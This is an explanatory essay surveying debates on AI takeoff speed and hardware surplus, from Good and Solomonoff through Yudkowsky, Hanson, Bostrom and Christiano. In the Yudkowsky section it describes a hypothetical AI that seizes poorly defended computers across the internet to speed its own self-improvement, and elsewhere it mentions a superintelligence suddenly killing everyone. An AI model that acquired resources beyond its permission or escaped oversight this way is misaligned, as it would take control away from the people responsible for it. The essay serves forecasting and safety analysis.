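# Takeoff speed and hardware surplus: how fast human-level AI could become superhuman

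## What takeoff speed and hardware surplus mean

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than any person, and takeoff speed is the calendar time this takes. One argument for a short takeoff is that computers can easily copy a program. A single copy of an AI that matched a human professional might replace one worker, but whoever trained it might also own enough computers to run a million copies, and could set them all to work on designing better AI.

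Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model can then run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or together on one. Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which each instance is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The argument can also assume copies no better than a competent professional and rely on how many there are.

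Training is the computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. All copies share the same trained numbers, so adding one requires computing power to run it but no further training. Language models read and write tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so tokens per second roughly measure how fast a copy works.

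Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is AI that can do virtually all of that work far better than the best humans. Tom Davidson, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and some of a plumber's work. AGI by his definition could be one system or many narrower ones working together.

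### Where the clock starts and stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff from when a machine reaches human level to when one becomes radically superintelligent. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

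Davidson's takeoff starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, an isolated success such as automated driving could count as the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Automating a fifth of cognitive work corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of extra output, since world output is about $100 trillion and about half of that pays for labour.

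The length of a takeoff depends a good deal on where the measurement starts and ends. Davidson's median for the stretch from 20% to 100% is about three years, and he expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than one. The same forecast is therefore a three-year takeoff by his definition and a takeoff of months by Bostrom's, which Bostrom would call moderate. Davidson prefers the earlier start because he thinks the more important disagreement is over how long AI will spend below human level while already having enormous effects.

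Davidson's milestones also separate performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task if it is capable enough, but automating the task also requires enough computers to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. An AGI that needed half the world's chips for a single copy could perform many tasks without automating them. In Davidson's simulations, a shortage of computing power to run AI rarely delays automation, so the two milestones fall close together.

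Neither milestone requires that anyone has put the AI to use. Takeoff could also be measured by economic growth, for instance as the time from the year world output grows by 5% to the year it grows by 30%, but this measure would require the AI to be in use. Economists could measure growth easily, but bottlenecks and human caution might keep it low long after AI's abilities had risen sharply.

### Smooth progress can be fast

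Takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Speed is measured in elapsed time, while progress is discontinuous if AI leaps well beyond what its past record would have led people to expect. Davidson counts a jump as discontinuous if it delivers more than ten years of progress, at previous rates, all at once. He puts the chance of such a jump around human level at about 6%, but still expects superintelligence within a year of AGI. Scott Alexander's review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

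A takeoff could be both continuous and fast. If some measure of AI ability doubled every month, it would follow a steady trend and still be 4,096 times higher after a year. A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow, if a surprise discovery lifted AI to human level overnight but superintelligence took another thirty years of ordinary progress.

Many writers call smooth progress "slow takeoff", which has caused a lot of confusion. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that smooth progress may well take less calendar time, because AI at each stage helps build the next, whereas if progress is abrupt, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. This is a better argument about when AGI arrives than about how long takeoff lasts, since help from weaker AI brings AGI forward but doesn't necessarily shorten the interval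 between the weaker AI and AGI. In Davidson's model, if the difficulty of training AGI stays the same, a longer takeoff goes with an earlier AGI.

### Hardware surplus and its three origins

Most of the literature says "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang" for what is here a hardware surplus. The research group AI Impacts defines it in *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which developers complete the software for powerful AI when the world already has the hardware to run many such systems. The number of copies is a ratio:

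N = C / c

C is the computing power, in operations per second, the owner can give the AI, and c is the computing power one copy needs to work at a person's pace. There is a hardware surplus if N is large when the first AGI appears.

The alternative, according to AI Impacts, is that the software arrives while hardware is still expensive. The first AGI then costs so much to run that it stays rare. If a copy cost $10 million a year to run, a company would keep hiring people for almost everything.

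This rarity might not last. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a 2025 page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that takes up a significant fraction of the world's computing power. That AI might still discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand faster successors. There is plenty of room to improve efficiency, since a modern datacenter draws as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. But the example depends on the first AI already being a far better researcher than people are, because a single copy at the level of a human professional would add only one researcher to a field of thousands.

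A surplus could arise in three ways. In the oldest version, people buy computers for other purposes while AI software lags behind. Once someone finds the missing program, it can spread immediately to existing machines. Grace doubted that hardware would go unused like this. She argued that if it was cheap and useful, developers would already have used a lot of it on the way to human-level AI, partly to make up for poorer software.

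With today's methods, training itself creates the surplus. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) points out that training a large language model takes several orders of magnitude more computing than running one instance, so the cluster of chips that trained a model can run a great many copies once training ends. Amodei has this version in mind, as does Davidson, whose *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* counts only the training chips. Grace's objection has little force against it, because heavy use of hardware before AGI is what leaves so much available afterwards. But if AGI took very little computing to train, which Davidson estimates as under about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, its developers might not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. And while a cluster is running copies, it can't be used to train the next model or serve customers.

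Chips could also accumulate while training is on hold. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates this worry with an imaginary five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving throughout, so when the ban ends, developers can immediately train with far more computing power than before. They first gain a bigger training run, and so a better model, rather than more copies of a model they already have.

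This last case has given "overhang" a second common meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers have no agreed definition. The most common answer among the author's friends was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which the post considers a useless concept. It suggests that anyone who must use the term reserve it for how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That quantity can be large when N is small, and vice versa.

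### More, faster or better

A million copies of a competent professional are not obviously a superintelligence. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014) summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. Grace compares the three forms to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

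A hardware surplus makes it possible to run many copies of an AI, which points to collective superintelligence. But Bostrom's definition, as given in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires the group to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains. A million copies that together achieved about as much as a large company would not meet it.

Adding workers is also less versatile than adding speed. A group can only share a task that can be split into parts, and its members have to spend time communicating. In Grace's example of looking up a fact on the internet, someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching would find it only a little sooner than one. But groups can combine different knowledge and approaches.

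Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. The hardware surplus argument relies on one such case, in which many human-level AIs working as researchers invent AI that is better than they are.

### The argument in five premises

1. Many copies of the first AGI can run at once.
2. The copies can do AI research.
3. Their work adds up, so that a great many copies achieve far more than a few.
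4. The research yields better AI without new chips.
5. This happens quickly, in months rather than decades.

If all five are true, superintelligence follows soon after AGI.

The copies can do AI research almost by the definition of AGI, since most of that research is cognitive work. But the definition doesn't settle how much of the research is thinking. Researchers also test their ideas by training trial models, which takes chips that could otherwise run more copies.

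It is harder to say how much extra researchers working in parallel would speed up progress. Alexander cites the old remark that nine women cannot make a baby in a month, because some steps have to wait for others and communication reduces the gains from adding workers. He reports that Davidson's model no longer produces an explosion of progress if extra parallel researchers bring almost no benefit. His impression is that this result requires parameter values that do not match what economists observe elsewhere, but he acknowledges that nobody has ever observed 100 million disembodied workers.

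In the discussion below Grace's summary, Phil Goetz reported his own unpublished count of significant scientific advances. He found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. Goetz blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one doubted that science could keep up today's pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Goetz's figures fit both explanations. If organisation is the problem, extra copies of an AI would add very little unless they organised themselves better than scientists do. If the easy discoveries have already been made, extra copies would add a lot, but each advance would take more work than the last.

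The premise about chips matters because making more of them requires building factories, which thinking alone can't do, while better software can run on existing machines. In 2023, Davidson estimated that human effort alone was doubling the amount the same chips could do about once a year. He estimated that AGIs would multiply the research effort more than tenfold, and that the next doubling might then take a month or less. More efficient software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who could then improve the software further. This cycle is called the software feedback loop.

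Progress could be slow even if every other premise held. If superintelligence were five models away, each model took three months to train, and each was needed to design the next, takeoff would last at least fifteen months, no matter how many copies of the AI were working. Davidson says that long training runs and expensive experiments could slow progress, and that software might be much harder to improve by then, but he still expects superintelligence within a year.

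Moderate doubts about the premises compound. Someone who gave each of the five an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would see about a 33% chance that all five are true. Even if the argument fails, takeoff could still be fast, because chips may improve too. Davidson expects AI to automate a good part of chip research years before AGI, in which case the world's stock of computing could already be growing very quickly when the first AGI arrives.

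## 1965 to 2014: the argument that hardware would be plentiful before AI software existed

The hardware surplus argument grew out of an older one that requires only a single machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

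Good's argument begins with a machine that is already superintelligent, so he left open how long it would take to get there from human level. He also gave no rate for later improvements, so each machine could take a decade to design the next. He did think that people would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, before they could build the first superintelligent machine.

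Later writers used the rate of hardware improvement to estimate how fast AI would improve. Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, made a version of this argument in 1985. If processors double in speed every two years, and human-level AI running on them takes over their design, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years. But this assumes that chip factories speed up as much as the designers do. If a factory still takes three years to build, the designers have to wait for it.

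### The later the insight, the more copies

In the 1980s and 1990s, several forecasters dated the arrival of AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared estimates of that power with the trend in hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Critics replied that a fast computer doesn't come with the right program. Proponents of the surplus argument accept this, but point out that if nobody can write the program, computers will keep getting cheaper while people look for it, so hardware will be plentiful by the time they find it.

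Suppose a fixed budget buys twice as much computing every T years, and one day becomes just enough to run one human-level copy. If the software arrives d years after that, the same budget runs

N = 2^(d/T)

copies. With a doubling time of two years, a delay of ten years allows 32 copies, twenty years about a thousand, and forty years about a million. No factory has to be built after the discovery, which removes the difficulty with Solomonoff's version.

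The owner could also use the extra hardware to run fewer copies faster. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, listed four reasons to expect a rapid transition, with speed first and the ease of copying software second. Unlike a brain, which runs at a fixed rate, a program can move to faster machines as they appear. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AI at far above human speed by the time anyone can write the software.

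Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon developed these points in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), calling the surplus a "computing overhang". They suggested that copies of an AI could spread across existing hardware and soon outnumber people. More machines always allow more copies, but a single copy runs faster only if its work can be divided among machines or if each processor is faster.

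### Yudkowsky's sudden jump

Late in 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an extremely rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

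Yudkowsky argued that natural selection built human brains, and human brains built science, but scientists have never been able to redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own program would change the thing doing the improving. His *Hard Takeoff* (2008) illustrates the difference most simply with a bond whose interest is either spent or reinvested. Constant effort produces linear growth, y = mt, but when the output feeds back into the effort, dy/dt = my and growth is exponential.

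He expected a loop of this kind either to die out or to accelerate rapidly. Smooth progress at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to passing through a keyhole. A reader objected that the equation doesn't require such precision, since m can have any value and no threshold separates fast progress from slow. The objection is correct, because with m at 3% a year the equation describes an ordinary economy.

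Yudkowsky's better defence was that human timescales are a narrow part of the possible range. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, so everything we would call a fast or slow takeoff fits within a factor of 10,000. A takeoff on a human timescale would therefore look like a coincidence, but only if processor speed sets the pace of research. If the AI has to wait for experiments or factories, a takeoff lasting months or years would not be surprising.

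A second mechanism is closer to the surplus argument. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough money to rent many more. He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself. The fifty years of work would still shrink to five, and every later improvement to the program would run on 10,000 times as much hardware.

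He compared this to piling up uranium. Each splitting atom sets off, on average, some number k of further splits. If k is below 1, a single split leads to 1/(1 − k) splits in total, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Adding uranium to the pile raises k without changing how uranium behaves. Similarly, an AI that had nearly stalled might start to run away because it had gained hardware, without any new idea.

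*Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December 2008, also contains the earliest traceable use of "hardware overhang". Yudkowsky did not define the term and introduced his example as "a subtler sort of hardware overhang", so it may well be older. He compared processors, which ran at two billion cycles a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second at best. Anything a brain does in a second or so must therefore take fewer than about a hundred sequential steps. He suspected that much of the brain's parallelism only makes up for this slowness, and that a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person even with less total computing power. One reader replied that the brain's parallelism performs useful computation. If so, the cluster would need far more computing power than Yudkowsky guessed.

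He had little enthusiasm for large numbers of copies. He wrote that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them are a poor substitute for one scientist who has read them all and can connect them directly. He wanted the extra hardware to go into one larger mind. If adding hardware to a single mind makes it much more intelligent, this strengthens his case for a jump, but it doesn't support the version in which a million professional-level copies work as a research department.

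Yudkowsky's third mechanism was insight. At some point an AI would understand AI theory well enough to write its own textbook, and could then improve every part of its design. He took human evolution as a hint that such thresholds exist, because human and chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy but produce very different results. He called the hint a light one because five million years separate the two species, which is enough time for many small changes to add up.

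### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson answered with a hypothetical company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked why anyone should find a self-improving AI more plausible than this business plan.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 they showed an audience of a thousand professionals the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had scattered. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would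 have helped them much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's picture as a series of inventions over decades, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways. In such a world, an isolated project, however clever, needs a huge advantage to make up for missing the improvements everyone else is making and sharing.

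Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process that produces improvements matter most, growth should have jumped when writing and science appeared. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Hanson thought that farming began when people had accumulated enough small skills with plants and animals to live in one place, and that industry depended on networks of specialists. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his scheme. That reply also weakens the scheme, because, as Hanson asked, why should the next such change accelerate growth if earlier ones don't explain past accelerations?

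By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the core argument was poorly supported. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that one AI could grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. He wrote that real economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, yet they still usually grow at a steady exponential rate because other factors hold them back. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it mastered nanotechnology, and much more afterwards. He added that his argument would hold equally well if the explosion took two years instead of a week.

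Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how far intelligence could improve beyond human level. Yudkowsky saw clear flaws in human thought, such as scientists spending little of their time on the key ideas and much of it on false leads. He guessed that correcting this alone could speed up the thinking part of research a thousandfold. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell you how to build a car. Both could be right, because the improvements may exist and still take a long time to find.

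In the live debate, Hanson accepted that intelligent machines would probably make the economy grow much faster, but he disputed that one team with a machine in a basement could outrun everyone else. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson extrapolated from past accelerations that the economy would double every month after the next great innovation, compared with about every 23 years at ordinary growth of 3% a year. Both sides therefore expected a huge acceleration, and most of Hanson's evidence is about who would benefit from it. His claim about small insights is the part that concerns speed. If progress in AI needs thousands of them, one discovery won't turn a mediocre program into a human-level one overnight, and the surplus hardware won't all come into use at once.

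### A slow search and a sudden finish

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg made the clearest early version of the surplus argument. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) began with the forecasters' argument that cheap hardware would exceed the brain's computing power within decades, that the software would follow within another twenty years, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. "Singularity" was a common term for the upheaval expected to follow human-level AI.

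Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), posted the day after they presented the work at a conference, explains why they doubted the second step. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had made no comparable leap. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often produced larger gains. They suspected that some of the work had to happen in sequence. Ten thousand people researching for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand people researching for ten, because good ideas are rare and researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next.

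If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, so any intelligence explosion will at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the constraint, the AI will arrive late, when hardware far exceeds what one copy needs, and the explosion can be abrupt. Sandberg concluded that an early singularity should be soft and a late one sharp, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

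The evidence for a late arrival is that adding researchers doesn't speed up research much. He didn't discuss the possibility that this may remain true when the researchers are copies of an AI. If so, a million copies won't speed up research much either, and a late but smooth takeoff is coherent. Faster copies would help somewhat, since they get through a sequence of thoughts sooner, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

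Sandberg thought a late, sharp takeoff was the dangerous case. Few societies would be prepared after decades of disappointment, developers would have little time to make the AI safe, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to cut corners. Slowing the improvement of chips would shrink the hardware surplus, but he could not see who would want to do that. He suggested trying to reach machine intelligence earlier by another route.

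That route was brain emulation, scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. Because an emulation copies a design that already works, its builders need to know how neurons behave, but they don't need to discover how intelligence works, as the builders of hand-written AI do. Emulation requires good scanning, accurate models of neurons and a great deal of computing power, and engineers can make steady progress on scanning by spending money. If computing power is the last of the three to arrive, the first emulation will barely fit on the largest computers and the surplus will be small.

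If neuron models are the last part of brain emulation to be developed, the hardware surplus can be as large as it would be for hand-written AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, reports his point that the order in which the technologies for emulation arrive affects how much warning people get. It also describes a dispute over whether an emulation would need only the connections between neurons and simple models of the cells, or also the chemistry of their membranes. The physicist Richard Jones thinks it would have to model molecules, and considers the project infeasible. A more detailed emulation needs more computing power, so a given stock of hardware can run fewer copies.

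Emulation could also start a feedback loop. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a summary of one of Shulman's posts from 2008, describes a project that emulates its own engineers once its emulations run faster than people. The emulated engineers then improve the emulations. The copies can do research from the start because they are copies of researchers.

### What each round of improvement buys

None of these writers could say how much a given amount of work would improve AI. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made this the central question and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI does mental work that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds, and those minds do more work. Whether the cycle accelerates depends on how much each round adds to the next. Researchers later expressed this as a single number, r, the returns to research effort.

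Yudkowsky listed evidence from human evolution, improvements in computer chips and chess programs, and described how people could argue over each. He proposed that both sides write down explicit curves relating investment to return.

Chess shows why they disagreed. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky discussed Michael Vassar's observation that human players seem to gain rank steadily as they study, while a program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing for the same steady gain. Yudkowsky's explanation was that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, examined enormous numbers of positions, while Kasparov had learned patterns that let him ignore most of them. Extra hardware would therefore help an AI a lot if it understood what it was doing, but very little otherwise. It's hard to know in advance which kind the first AGI would be.

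Yudkowsky's argument from evolution has a similar limit. Natural selection produced the human brain at a roughly constant or accelerating pace, with no sign that each improvement was exponentially harder than the last. This is some evidence against steep diminishing returns, but only up to the human level. For levels above that, he relied mainly on the visible flaws in human thought and on the argument that nothing makes the human level special.

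### Bostrom's rate of improvement

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself, so improving the AI also increases the effort available for improving it further.

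In the formula, a hardware surplus lowers recalcitrance because the owner can improve the system's performance by adding machines that already exist. It also raises optimization power if the copies of the system running on those machines do useful research.

Suppose an AI needs ten equal steps to get from human level to superintelligence, and human researchers, who supply one unit of optimization power, take a year per step when recalcitrance is 1. They would need ten years. If the first AGI arrives with a large hardware surplus that raises optimization power to 100, and recalcitrance stays at 1, each step takes a hundredth of a year and all ten take about five weeks.

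Suppose instead that recalcitrance doubles after every step. The steps now require 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 units of effort, or 1,023 in total. At 100 units a year, they take a little over ten years, so the rising difficulty cancels the entire hundredfold gain. The first six steps take less than eight months, and the last takes about five years.

The example leaves out the feedback that Bostrom thought would follow the crossover. If each step also makes the AI a better researcher, optimization power grows beyond 100.

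| Recalcitrance after each step | Optimization power after each step | Time for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| stays at 1 | stays at 100 | about 5 weeks |
| doubles | stays at 100 | about 10 years |
| doubles | grows by half | about 6 months |
| doubles | doubles | about 5 weeks |

The initial hundredfold rise is the same in every row. The difference between five weeks and ten years depends on whether the AI's research skill grows as quickly as the difficulty of the research. The hardware surplus determines how fast the process starts, but has much less influence on whether it continues.

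A hundredfold rise in optimization power may also take far more than a hundred times the hardware. Yudkowsky cautiously guessed that 10,000 times the computing power produced a tenfold gain. If the same relation held at higher levels, a hundredfold gain would take 100 million times the computing power. If computing power doubled every two years, a surplus that large would take about 53 years to build up, and the missing insight would have to remain undiscovered all that time.

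Bostrom's formula can't settle any of this, because it is true by definition. Recalcitrance is whatever effort turns out to be needed per unit of improvement, and intelligence has no agreed unit. But anyone who uses the formula has to state whether they expect optimization power or recalcitrance to change, and by how much.

### An insight or a bigger computer

Hardware can pile up unused only if the last thing AI needs is an idea. Yudkowsky firmly believed that it was. In the 2011 debate he said that one or two insights about the architecture of a mind might be enough, and described a small team that finds them and builds "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson had more sympathy for the view of Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project was entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat thought that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. On this view, AI needed a vast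 amount of knowledge, which people would have to supply bit by bit.

Some of their readers guessed better. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suggested that the program for a real AI would be fairly small, and that the mind would consist of a huge number of numerical connections produced by learning. Some years later, MinibearRex's *I Heart CYC* reopened the discussion of Lenat. The commenter aaronde noted there that people start with a set of instructions smaller than much existing software and learn almost everything they know, and wrote that perhaps AI learned slowly because computers weren't powerful enough yet.

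Developers have since built their most capable systems largely by training neural networks with more and more computing power. New ideas mattered too, but companies bought machines in order to make the AI, rather than leaving cheap machines idle until a final insight arrived. By Sandberg's reasoning, developers should then be able to run few extra copies, because the first human-level AI would use all of the largest computer they could afford. But he had not separated the computing power needed to create an AI from the power needed to run it. Training takes far more, so a surplus can exist even when hardware is the constraint.

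The claim that the change would be sudden is harder to defend, because a company that can reach human-level AI by spending more on hardware can reach something slightly worse by spending a little less. This argument became central to Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky.

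## 2015 to 2020: the argument for gradual progress

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued against a sudden jump. He thought he and those who expected a fast takeoff mostly agreed about what superintelligence could do, but disagreed about the years before it. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world before anyone built superintelligence. His opponents expected the world to still look much like 2018 at that point, except that one project would be about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

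In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a section-by-section commentary on the essay and then argued about it with Christiano in an online chat. The transcript contains both (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in ordinary times. If output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again in 2035, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, even though annual growth would have risen from about 3% to 100% in about five years.

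His slow takeoff could therefore still be very fast in calendar time. In the chat he guessed that when AI first contributed about as much as people did, its usefulness would take about a year to double. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the times kept halving, as in Solomonoff's series, all the doublings would fit into two years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises part of his argument, points out that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

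Yudkowsky objected to measuring takeoff by economic growth. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy, so output would keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* notes that little economic effect would count against a slow takeoff with large economic consequences, but AI's abilities could still be rising gradually.

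### A slightly worse AI, slightly earlier

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. He supported this with a financial argument. If a company can raise the money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much and train an AGI that could merely transform it, because they would have had six months of enormous profits.

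The same reasoning weakens the older argument for a hardware surplus. Suppose an efficient program could run a human-level AI on $1 million worth of computers, but people could write a clumsy program several years sooner that needed $1 billion worth. Somebody would spend the billion, so the first AGI would use all the hardware its owner could afford. The efficient program would eventually allow a thousand copies for the same money, but developers would reach it through many smaller improvements and use each one as it came.

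Christiano predicted that competition would drive companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before AGI arrived, until the main thing they lacked was skilled people. By then they would already have taken the cheap opportunities to make AI much better.

Yudkowsky accepted that AGI would have precursors, but denied that their effects would be proportional to how close they came to it. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thought that obstacles outside the technology would limit many of AI's benefits. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if permission to sell it takes years.

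Christiano replied that large surprises mostly come from fields in which nobody has spent much. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, came when DeepMind, a large laboratory, took on a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He thought even that jump was equivalent to only a few years of progress. Once the leading projects have made the easy improvements, a newcomer should rarely be able to overtake them suddenly.

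Yudkowsky asked how this fitted Nvidia, which Christiano himself said was selling chips at ten times their cost. Christiano answered that the market had been too small for rivals to bother with, and predicted that competition would soon erode the markup. It didn't, and Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips even as investment rose enormously. Its success shows that heavy spending doesn't guarantee that rivals will catch up quickly. But a company keeping its lead is different from a technology improving suddenly, and Nvidia's success is much weaker evidence that AI will do the latter.

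### Chimpanzees and people

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was Yudkowsky's comparison between people and chimpanzees. On this argument, if the AI just before AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and the next small improvement will make it vastly more capable.

He answered that natural selection did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. It favours animals that leave more offspring, and a talent for science would hardly help a chimpanzee do that. A quality that is not being selected for can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise much more steadily.

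Christiano took the same approach to the idea that AI lacks one crucial ingredient, without which it can't become general enough to learn almost anything. He saw little sign that past AI applications had depended on such ingredients. He argued that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general AIs will be weak and people will improve them from there.

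Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. Selection for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals gave people brains that could also design reactors, with no further change to the brain. Evolution had time to add only a modest number of genes after the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. He concluded that small changes in a mind's design can sometimes give it a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

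He agreed that the first general AI might have a simpler mind than a chimpanzee. But it could also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as exact arithmetic and skill at writing code. Its owners could also make its "brain" a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, which nobody can do with a person. This last point is another hardware surplus argument, and it holds only if the extra chips are available. If competition has already pushed the leading projects to use nearly all the hardware they can get, as Christiano expected, they can't suddenly add a hundred times more.

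A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* argues that simple changes of this kind probably existed, since humans did evolve, and that the remaining disagreement is whether human designers would fail to find them. Unlike evolution, thousands of AI researchers are deliberately looking for such changes, so they are more likely to find a powerful one early, while their systems are still too weak for it to be dangerous. Yudkowsky allowed that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. He also thought that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, slightly favored Christiano's view.

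### When AI overtakes its developers

Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improving AI to a pile of uranium in which each splitting atom sets off k further splits. The pile behaves very differently when k is 1.001 than when it is 0.999, so he argued that the mediocre stage might last only a month, or an hour.

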